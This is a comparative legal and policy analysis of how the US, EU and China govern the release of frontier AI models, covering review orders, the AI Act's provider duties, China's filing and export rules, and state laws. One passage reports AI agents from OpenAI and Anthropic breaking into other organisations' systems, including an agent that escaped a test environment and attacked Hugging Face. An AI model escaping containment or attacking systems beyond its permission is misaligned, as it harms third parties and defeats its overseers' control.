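The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. It accepts that no single step amounts to a licensing system, but says the government now sets the standards for a model, influences who gets it first and decides when the public can have it. In its view, the order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's change of plan two weeks later shows that the threat worked.

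The think tank also worries that officials could use this power to favour particular parties or companies. Hypothetically, they could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. Secrecy makes the power more dangerous because outsiders might never learn that officials had favoured anyone.

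The administration says the review is voluntary, and the order's disclaimer supports this. OpenAI's restriction was also short. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Giving defenders a model first lets them repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model to find them.

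The defensive purpose is a good reason for early access, but it doesn't rebut the claim about licensing, since many licences exist to protect national security. The short delay doesn't rebut it either, because OpenAI expected the process to recur for later models.

Whether the review is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. If Sacks's account is right, the order against Anthropic followed a refusal, but that dispute was about a particular weakness in Fable 5, not about joining the review. OpenAI complied, so its case does not show what would have happened if it had gone ahead anyway. HSF Kramer nevertheless considers staying out a significant risk for a developer, because the government could impose export controls at the last minute.

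HSF Kramer also reports that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before the June order. This cooperation did not protect Anthropic from the order, whereas a licence at least lets its holder do the licensed act lawfully until the authority changes or revokes it.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the think tank's. If officials ask a leading American developer to delay a closed model, the developer probably needs their consent in practice to release it. There is much less evidence that every advanced model needs consent, and developers of open models appear not to need it.

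### Criteria, reasons and appeals

A comparison with BIS's ordinary export licences shows which parts of a formal licensing system are present.

| Feature | Ordinary BIS licence | Executive order and August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | BIS publishes rules and a control list | Classified threshold, which officials share with developers as appropriate |
| Decision | BIS decides, with other agencies | The NSA director designates the model; it is unclear who has the last word on partners or release |
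| Time limit | 90 days in principle | Up to 30 days of government access; no known deadline for approving partners or a public release |
| Reasons | BIS tells the applicant why it intends to refuse | The order contains no duty to give reasons |
| Appeal | The applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department | The order provides no appeal and creates no right that a company can enforce in court |

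The order has the beginnings of a licensing system, because it names an official to apply a test, but developers have no formal way to challenge the result. Organisations that want to become trusted partners are in an even weaker position, because the criteria and the names of those already chosen are not public.

Some information would stay private even under a formal licence. BIS gives its reasons to the applicant and generally keeps individual licence decisions confidential. The June order against Anthropic was a formal licence requirement, yet it had no published threshold.

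The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to define that power and add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would make officials more accountable, but some would be hard to use within a 30-day review. If a court took three months to hear a developer's case, it would rule long after the planned release date.

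### A bank, its contractor and its subsidiary

On 27 June 2026, an American bank is using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its payment software. Anthropic has vetted the bank, and Commerce has exempted it from the licence requirement. The bank chooses which employees will use the model, since neither Anthropic nor Commerce has approved them individually. An Indian engineer on its New York staff can use Mythos 5 because the exemption extends to a trusted partner's foreign employees.

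The bank then hires a security contractor to check the flaws the model has found, as Project Glasswing's members often did. If the bank only sends the contractor a list of flaws, the contractor does not need access to the model. Nobody has approved the contractor, but it has received some of the model's most sensitive results.

The contractor finds the work slow and asks for logins. These let its engineers query Mythos 5 directly, although only the bank has approved those engineers. The June order restricted access by foreign persons, so it did not bar the contractor's American engineers in the United States. Their access depends on the bank's contract with Anthropic. But the exemption, as Mondaq describes it, does not clearly cover a Canadian engineer at the contractor, because she works for neither the trusted partner nor Anthropic.

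Anthropic might not notice the difference, since all these engineers use the bank's account. But Commerce has ordered Anthropic, not the bank, to get a licence. A careless decision by the bank could therefore leave Anthropic providing access that the exemption does not cover.

The bank also wants its London subsidiary to use the model. The subsidiary is incorporated in Britain and is therefore a foreign person. Commerce has approved its parent, but Mondaq's account mentions only partners and their employees, not partners' subsidiaries. A London branch would be part of the same legal entity as the bank, so its staff would be the bank's own employees. They would have a better claim to the exemption, even if they did the same work.

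Commerce lifted the controls three days later, so none of these people then needed a licence. Anthropic still had to decide whether a member could share its access. The executive order allows the government to help select a trusted partner, but does not specify whether that choice covers the partner's contractors or subsidiaries. The access logs that Axios describes are part of the review before release and would not necessarily show who used the model afterwards.

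### Direct access, resale and customer-held copies

With direct access, the review can delay when a developer starts selling a model to the public. After the release, ordinary customers do not need the government's approval, as was the case for OpenAI's customers after the broad launch of GPT-5.6.

Members can also get access through a platform that resells the model. A Glasswing member could use Mythos Preview through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic had to admit the member to its programme first. The executive order deals with AI developers and gives cloud companies no separate role in choosing partners. A cloud company that hosted a covered model would presumably have to follow the list of partners that the developer and the government had agreed.

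The first approval would matter more if the customer held a copy of the model's weights. If a developer gave a hospital the weights of a closed model, the model would still be closed and the review could apply before delivery. The hospital could then let a contractor use its copy without the developer's knowledge. If the developer published the weights, the August framework would no longer apply to the model.

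## The European Union's rules on placing models on the market

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires no general licence for advanced AI models, but developers take on a set of duties once a model is on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties, and it can restrict a model's access to the market or order a recall. Under the Act, a model stays available until the Commission acts, whereas in the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic had to get a licence before it could continue serving foreigners.

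### Duties, a filing and a power to halt

Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document each model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that is only good at a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count.

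The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. It may learn this before training starts, because it has to book the chips in advance. The developer can train and sell the model without waiting for a reply. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

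The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce risks or recall it. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a developer does not need a favourable evaluation to release a model.

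The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

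European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have used that power yet.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in education or critical infrastructure. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on 2 August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

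### The roles in Article 3

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the Act's terms. A "provider" develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

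A developer therefore places a model on the market only once. If it sells French customers direct access to the model in March and adds access through Amazon's cloud in June, its duties begin in March.

Article 3 defines three other terms only for AI systems, such as a chatbot built around a model. A "deployer" uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. (In some American state laws, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others.) A "distributor" is a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or for the supplier's own use in the EU. Article 3 has no equivalent term for a company that distributes a model on its own.

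### Networks, clouds and copies

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions four ways of placing a model on the market: software libraries, interfaces through which programs query the model, direct downloads and physical copies. The European Commission adds offering the model through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's own machines, and building it into a chatbot or mobile app.

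The EU rule is function-based in this respect, because it depends on whether customers can use the model and not on who has custody of it. A developer has supplied the model to a bank in Madrid whether the bank queries it on a server in Virginia or runs the weights on its own servers. The abandoned control on weights from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered only the second case.

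The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees may have to argue its case in court.

A developer may also have duties even if it sells nothing in the EU. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into accounting software and sells the software in Portugal. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the software goes on sale there. The American developer is the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products.

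A contract can determine which company has a provider's duties, but it cannot remove them. If the American developer has excluded the EU, the Brazilian company becomes the provider and would have to document a model that someone else trained, perhaps without access to the training records.

Developers that publish their weights under free and open-source terms do not have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

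Z.ai's terms ask large hosts for a security review, and it isn't clear whether terms like these would qualify. Under the guidelines, restrictions that apply above a certain number of users disqualify a developer, but proportionate safety terms do not. Z.ai's review applies to large companies but has a safety purpose, so a lawyer could argue either way. The question matters only for models without systemic risk.

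### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is 10^25. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its own documents with 10^22 operations uses about 0.03 per cent of the original amount, far below the threshold. A company that continues training the model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more computing power for them.

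A company that neither knows nor can estimate how much computation the original developer used must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that modifies the model in the example with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore be a provider only if it neither knew nor could estimate the original figure. Developers can prevent this problem by disclosing the figure.

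Estimates of training computation may be off by up to 30 per cent. A company that estimates its modification at 9 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold in this example.

The new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive change will affect the risks.

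The indicator works less well for safeguards, which a company may be able to remove with very little computation. A company that retrains a model to help with cyberattacks has arguably changed the model's systemic risk, even if the retraining used a thousandth of the original computation. Since the one-third threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could still call that company a provider, though the company would reply that it had relied on the Commission's threshold.

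It can also be hard to say who modified a model, for example when a customer sends training examples over the network and the developer's servers do the fine-tuning. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would point to the developer here, even though the customer chose the data. Custody of the weights does not matter, however, for deciding whether the developer has supplied the model.

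### A model under a cloud company's brand

A cloud company in Ireland that sells another company's model under its own brand is the provider if it commissioned the model, because Article 3 defines providers to include companies that have a model developed and market it under their own name.

The answer is less clear if the cloud company has only renamed an existing model. It uses its own trademark, but it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The developer's name may not appear in the product. On a strict reading, neither company meets every part of the definition.

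The Commission would probably treat the developer as the provider. Under the guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model to another business in the EU, which here is the cloud company. The developer presumably supplies it under its own name, even if the cloud company later renames it. But the guidelines contain no example of a rebranded model, so a court could decide otherwise.

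Who counts as the provider is less in doubt when a platform sells a model under the developer's name, as Amazon Bedrock does with Claude. Under the guidelines, a developer remains the provider when it uploads a model to a repository run by someone else, and the same reasoning fits a cloud company's catalogue.

If the platform only hosts the model, it appears to have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models, because those rules bind providers. It may have duties if it sells a finished application. A cloud company that builds a chatbot on the model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that chatbot, while one that passes on another company's chatbot may be a distributor.

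The boundary between a model and a system may also cause disputes. Article 3 defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A hosted model with an interface and safety filters arguably fits this definition, so a platform cannot assume it is hosting only a model.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models likewise apply to providers. To remove Claude from Bedrock in the EU, the Commission would have to order Anthropic to withdraw it, and Anthropic would have to get AWS to comply. AWS complied in June when Anthropic asked it to cut off Fable 5.

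### A few members, or members who pay nothing

Article 3 sets no minimum number of customers, and a model can count as placed on the market without being offered to the public. A developer that sells a model to five European banks has therefore placed it on the EU market, even if it refuses all other customers. China's filing rules, by contrast, exclude services that a company does not offer to the public.

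Free access is harder to assess. Article 3 expressly includes supply free of charge, but only as part of a commercial activity. If a developer gives a bank free credits for a service it normally sells, the credits look commercial because the bank is a potential customer. Lending the model to a university for a safety study looks less commercial. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules.

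A developer might instead call its members' access a research phase, because Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That description would be plausible if members only tested the model and reported its faults, but much less so if they used it to find and repair flaws in their own live systems, as Project Glasswing's members did.

In April 2026 European authorities had almost no insight into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies that the news outlet Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it.

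In May, Regnier said that Anthropic owed the Commission assurances about the model's risks. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), he said the issue was not whether Europeans had access, and pointed to the AI Act and EU cybersecurity law. His remarks suggest that the Commission did not think a restricted release put the model outside its authority, but they were not a formal finding that Anthropic had placed Mythos on the market.

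According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, restricting access to vetted partners helps a developer meet its duties under the Act but does not remove them. The article compares this restriction with the staged access that EU guidance suggests for reducing systemic risk. Anthropic has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

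ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Letting a public agency test a model is only weakly commercial, so ENISA's access alone would probably not count as placing Mythos 5 on the market.

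For Mythos 5, the members may not matter much, because it shares an underlying model with the public Fable 5. The Commission treats everything a developer does with a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life. If Anthropic has sold Fable 5 in the EU, it has arguably already placed the underlying model on the market, and its duties extend to the restricted version. The case is harder for a model like Mythos Preview if its developer releases no public version.

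### Internal use and the summer's incidents

The guidelines also count a company's internal use of its own model as placing it on the market if the model's work is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that uses its own model to decide claims would meet that test, but a company that uses one to summarise staff meetings probably would not. The test is less clear for a developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for a product it sells, since it could perhaps have written the code without the model.

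Recital 97 also treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and markets that system or puts it into service. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction". Putting a system into service includes using it oneself in the EU, so a developer might place its model on the market just by building it into an internal coding tool for staff in Dublin. The objection is that Article 3 requires someone to supply the model, and a recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a new duty.

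Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies to models that a company uses internally but never releases. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. One argument for applying the Act is that it can cover a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. An argument against is that the Act excludes scientific research and testing before a model reaches the market.

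The dispute became more urgent after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. One of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

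The Commission has a good case if the models were already on the EU market, because the duty to reduce systemic risk continues throughout a model's life, including during tests. The guidelines also treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as incidents that its developer must report.

If a model had never reached the market, the developer could rely on the testing exclusion and deny that it was the model's provider. The Commission could answer that developers must notify it of some models before training ends, so at least part of the Act applies before release. That argument is convincing for a model the developer is preparing to sell, but weaker for one it intends to keep to itself.

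### The four arrangements under the AI Act

In this table, an American developer supplies a model with systemic risk to a private hospital in Lyon. Nobody needs a licence in any of the four cases.

| Arrangement | Does the supply place the model on the EU market? | Who has the provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Yes, if it is the first supply in the EU | Developer |
| Platform resale | Yes, if it is the first supply in the EU | Normally the developer; the cloud company if it commissioned the model or modified it enough |
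| Member access | Yes, if it is the first supply in the EU and part of a commercial activity, even without payment | Developer |
| Customer-held copy | Yes, if it is the first supply in the EU | Developer; also the hospital, for its own version, if it modifies the model enough and places that version on the market |

The four arrangements differ more when the Commission wants to stop the hospital from using the model. An order to the developer is enough unless the hospital has its own copy, although in platform resale the cloud company must also cooperate.

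If a French hospital holds its own copy of a model's weights, the developer can only ask the hospital to delete them. The Commission cannot use its powers over providers against a hospital that merely uses the model. A French authority could act against a diagnostic system that the hospital runs on the model, but only if that system broke the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems.

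## China's filing rules for services offered to the public

China's main rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, in practice before launch. Under these rules, a developer can train a model, and a bank can use one for its own staff, without filing anything. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, can apply to a sale to a single customer.

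### Articles 2 and 17

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August.

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA translation) covers the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered it to the mainland public. The measures therefore apply when a service is offered to the public, regardless of how much computation the developer used or who has custody of the weights. A developer that launches a public service also has duties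 about how it trained the model, such as using data from lawful sources.

Article 17 adds a second condition. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly qualifies, but a public tool that removes the background from product photographs arguably does not. The tool's provider would still have to follow the rest of the Measures.

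Foreign companies cannot avoid the Measures by keeping servers abroad. If a foreign service reaches the mainland and breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it under Article 20, which presumably include blocking it.

### What a developer submits

The Measures require an assessment and an algorithm filing but do not list the documents to submit. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes testing requirements that took effect in November 2025. Developers must check their training data and find at least 96 per cent of it safe. Before launch, a chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers.

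Unsafe material includes violence, discrimination, calls to subvert the state and the unlawful use of people's images. These tests mostly cover content, whereas the American review of frontier models covers their ability to help with cyberattacks.

A provider files through its local internet office, according to 人民網日本語版's *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (2025), and the CAC publishes the results nationally. Officials who later inspect a service can ask the provider to explain its training data, its rules for labelling that data, and how its algorithms work.

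### A filing or a licence?

The wording of the Measures supports calling this a filing. Article 23 covers administrative permits separately, and a provider needs one only if another law or regulation requires it. Article 17 does not require providers to wait for an answer and gives officials no express power to refuse. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found that the final Measures were more tolerant of immature services than the draft published that April. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), an entry in a database of regulation, classifies the duty as a "business registration requirement".

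Official practice looks much more like licensing. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first stage targeted models that had not been through the filing process. In Shanghai, the local internet office had 15 large platforms remove unfiled AI products and the advertisements and tutorials for them. Most penalties nationwide were for harmful content or for missing filings and registrations. By July 2026 another campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), but that figure covers all kinds of violations.

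Apple's filing suggests how long a company may have to wait. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports that Apple completed the filing for its Apple Intelligence service on 8 July 2026, which raised expectations that the AI features would soon reach mainland iPhones. The filing number appears to contain the date 16 June 2025. If Apple applied then, the process took almost 13 months, but the digits may mean something else.

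For a public chatbot, the filing therefore appears to work as a licence. A developer whose model fails the tests is not allowed to launch it, and one that launches without filing risks having its product removed. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) refers to China's "licencing regime". That description depends on how officials apply the Measures, since Article 17 alone would support a weaker duty. The official counts do not settle whether filing works as a licence, because they include only completed filings and do not show how many applicants the CAC turned away.

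### Apps built on a filed model

Many companies offer AI products without training a model themselves. If their app calls a model that has already been through the filing process, they can instead register with the local authorities, which is a lighter procedure. They must also display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

For example, a travel company in Chengdu might build a chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen, which Alibaba has already filed. The travel company registers the chatbot locally and displays Qwen's filing number, and Alibaba does not have to file again. An official who finds a problem with the chatbot can see which company runs it and whose model it uses. None of the American or European rules deals so clearly with a model that one company develops and another offers to the public.

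The developer may also have its own duties as a supplier. China's earlier rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, apply to companies that offer such services and to those that give them technical support. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), both kinds of company must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

The lighter procedure is harder to apply when a company changes the model. If the travel company retrains Qwen on its own data, it is no longer offering exactly the model that Alibaba filed. The Measures set no threshold for such changes, unlike the European Commission's guidelines. A company whose chatbot calls an unfiled model cannot use the lighter procedure.

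The official totals have grown quickly. The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the later figures come from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
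| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local offices registered 224 applications in September and October 2026, compared with 330 in all of 2025. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations outnumbered new filings by 520 to 497, whereas filings had been well ahead the year before. These figures count services and applications, so they do not show how many models or companies China has.

### Who counts as "the public"?

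Article 2 expressly excludes internal company tools, such as a model that only a Shanghai insurer's employees use to summarise claims. The exclusion still applies if the insurer sends customers letters that the model drafted, because the customers are not using the service. If the insurer lets customers use the same model through a chatbot on its website, it is offering a service to the public.

A service sold only to businesses is harder to classify. Article 22 defines users as "organizations and individuals", so a business customer can be a user. It also treats a company as a provider even if it supplies its service through a programming interface. But the service must still reach "the public". A system built for one steelmaker hardly does, while a subscription that any company in China can buy looks much more public. This distinction is an inference from the wording of Articles 2 and 22,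 and a regulator could draw the line elsewhere.

Official practice makes the distinction less important for many developers. Customers who want to build and register public apps must use a model that is already on file, so a developer that has not filed will lose them. Other developers may not have to file under Article 17 because their services have little to do with public opinion. A model that reads engineering drawings for factories is one example, even if it is on sale to every factory in the country.

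An app that anyone can use after joining a membership scheme is almost certainly offered to the public. Article 9 requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users, so the drafters evidently expected public services to have them. Calling those users members makes no difference if the provider accepts everyone who fills in the form.

A service offered only to a closed group has a better claim to be private. If a medical association offered a model only to 300 hospitals it had vetted, much as American developers do with trusted partners, it could cite Article 2's mention of industry associations and professional bodies. Its claim would be weaker if it admitted any hospital that paid a fee. Both conclusions are interpretations, since the text sets no minimum number of users and does not mention selective admission.

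### Limits on sending models abroad

The 2023 Measures do not restrict what a Chinese developer offers only to foreigners. On 16 October 2026, however, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Companies would be banned from exporting six of them and would need a licence to export the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The banned technologies would include certain tools for generating malicious code and models trained on what China classifies as "core data". Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for comments.

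A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for overall performance, safety, number of calls or some other measure. The abandoned American control on weights used the same figure for training operations.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model was thought to have passed the first test by 20 October, because the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four had passed the second. The third test could cover far more models, since the ministries have not named a ranking body and a high rank on one narrow measure might be enough. Developers can measure their own training runs, but they cannot know a model's rank in advance because it depends on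 how rival models score.

Whether a licence is needed depends as much on how the customer receives the model as on the model's size. According to the commerce ministry's answers to journalists, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For example, a bank in Jakarta can query a Chinese model with 2.4 trillion parameters over the network without a licence being needed. The developer needs a licence to install the model on the bank's own servers, but may qualify for an automatic licence if it installs the model on a cloud it owns in Indonesia.

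The June order against Anthropic depended on the idea that giving a foreigner access to a model is an export. The ministry thus rejected that idea for its own catalogue.

Publishing the weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says should be granted almost as soon as the developer applies. Models that are already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

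One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is final, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells any of the listed technologies abroad, licenses them for use abroad or lets a foreign owner take control of them. Licensing model weights to a foreign customer, for example, requires registration. This registration is separate from the similarly named one for apps that call a filed model. It is also weaker than an export licence, because its stated purpose is to inform the government about exports and guard against risks. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and have since published models and licensed them abroad, according to a state-media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

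Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of new models. The timing suggests that the proposal influenced them. But Alibaba also earns more from a model that only it can supply, and the draft would make it easy to publish most models. Alibaba's decision is therefore weak evidence that the government has stopped developers from releasing weights.

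### The four arrangements under Chinese rules

The table covers a general-purpose Chinese chatbot model that could influence public opinion. The last column shows what would apply if the October draft were final, for a model that would need an export licence and whose weights are not yet public.

| Arrangement | Customers in mainland China | Customers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Developer files if the service is open to the public | No licence for access; automatic licence possible if the developer moves the weights to its own cloud abroad |
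| Platform resale | Developer files; the cloud company can register if it calls the filed model, but its position is less clear if it runs its own copy | Licence to send the weights to another company's cloud |
| Member access | Probably no filing for a closed, vetted group; filing if anyone can join | No licence for access |
| Customer-held copy | No filing for internal use; the customer files or registers if it offers a public service | Licence |

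A company that offers the public a model running on the customer's own device may still have to file. Three of the services that completed the filing process in September and October 2026 run generative AI on mobile phones, according to ABC Color. In these cases the phone maker or developer files, rather than the phone's owner. For customers abroad, the commerce ministry would treat a lightweight model on a local device as outside the export controls, even though the customer holds a copy.

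## American state laws and bills on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws on companies that develop the most powerful AI models. None of these laws requires a licence. A developer must publish certain documents and report serious incidents, but it can release a model without the state's permission. The laws are relevant to licensing because legislators had to decide who counts as a developer and what counts as a release. Bills in Congress use much of the same wording, and some of them would let the federal government stop a release.

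### Who is a frontier developer?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces its definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computation, so the law can apply before the model is finished.

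A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies that control it, that it controls or that share its owner. Large developers must publish a safety framework setting out how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing a basic report on each new model and reporting serious incidents.

The revenue can come from any business, so a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. A research company that had spent $3 billion on training but had not yet earned any revenue would not qualify.

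A company that modifies someone else's model is harder to classify. California counts the operations in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues the training with 2 × 10^25. With a total of 1.1 × 10^26, the result appears to be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computation that "the person has used", and neither company has used 10^26 operations.

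If only a company's own computation counts, this frontier model has no frontier developer. If the second company must also count the first company's computation, a bank that fine-tunes a frontier model on its own letters becomes a frontier developer. The first reading is more plausible, because legislators probably did not want safety reports from every bank that fine-tunes a model. The European Commission's one-third indicator is clearer for companies to apply.

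### What "deploy" means

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers selling queries over a network, publishing the weights and giving a copy to one customer. The definition does not mention payment, whereas the EU's AI Act requires a commercial activity.

The one exception is that making a model available primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer can therefore lend the model to a university for safety tests, or load it onto a rented server to continue training, without deploying it.

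The exception probably doesn't cover most trusted partners. Project Glasswing's members, for example, used Mythos Preview mainly to repair their own software rather than to evaluate the model. A security firm that Anthropic hired to attack the model's safeguards would much more plausibly count as an evaluator.

The definition of "deploy" also fits cloud hosts. Amazon makes Claude available to third parties through Bedrock, so it deploys Claude under the ordinary meaning of that definition. But California imposes its duties on frontier developers, and Amazon did not train Claude. Anthropic has the duties because it trained the model and made it available to Amazon.

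A developer that keeps a model to itself has not deployed it, but it still has duties. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A large developer's safety framework must therefore cover models that only its own staff use.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also places duties only on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by placing duties on companies that supply computing power and requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer laws and bills of California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

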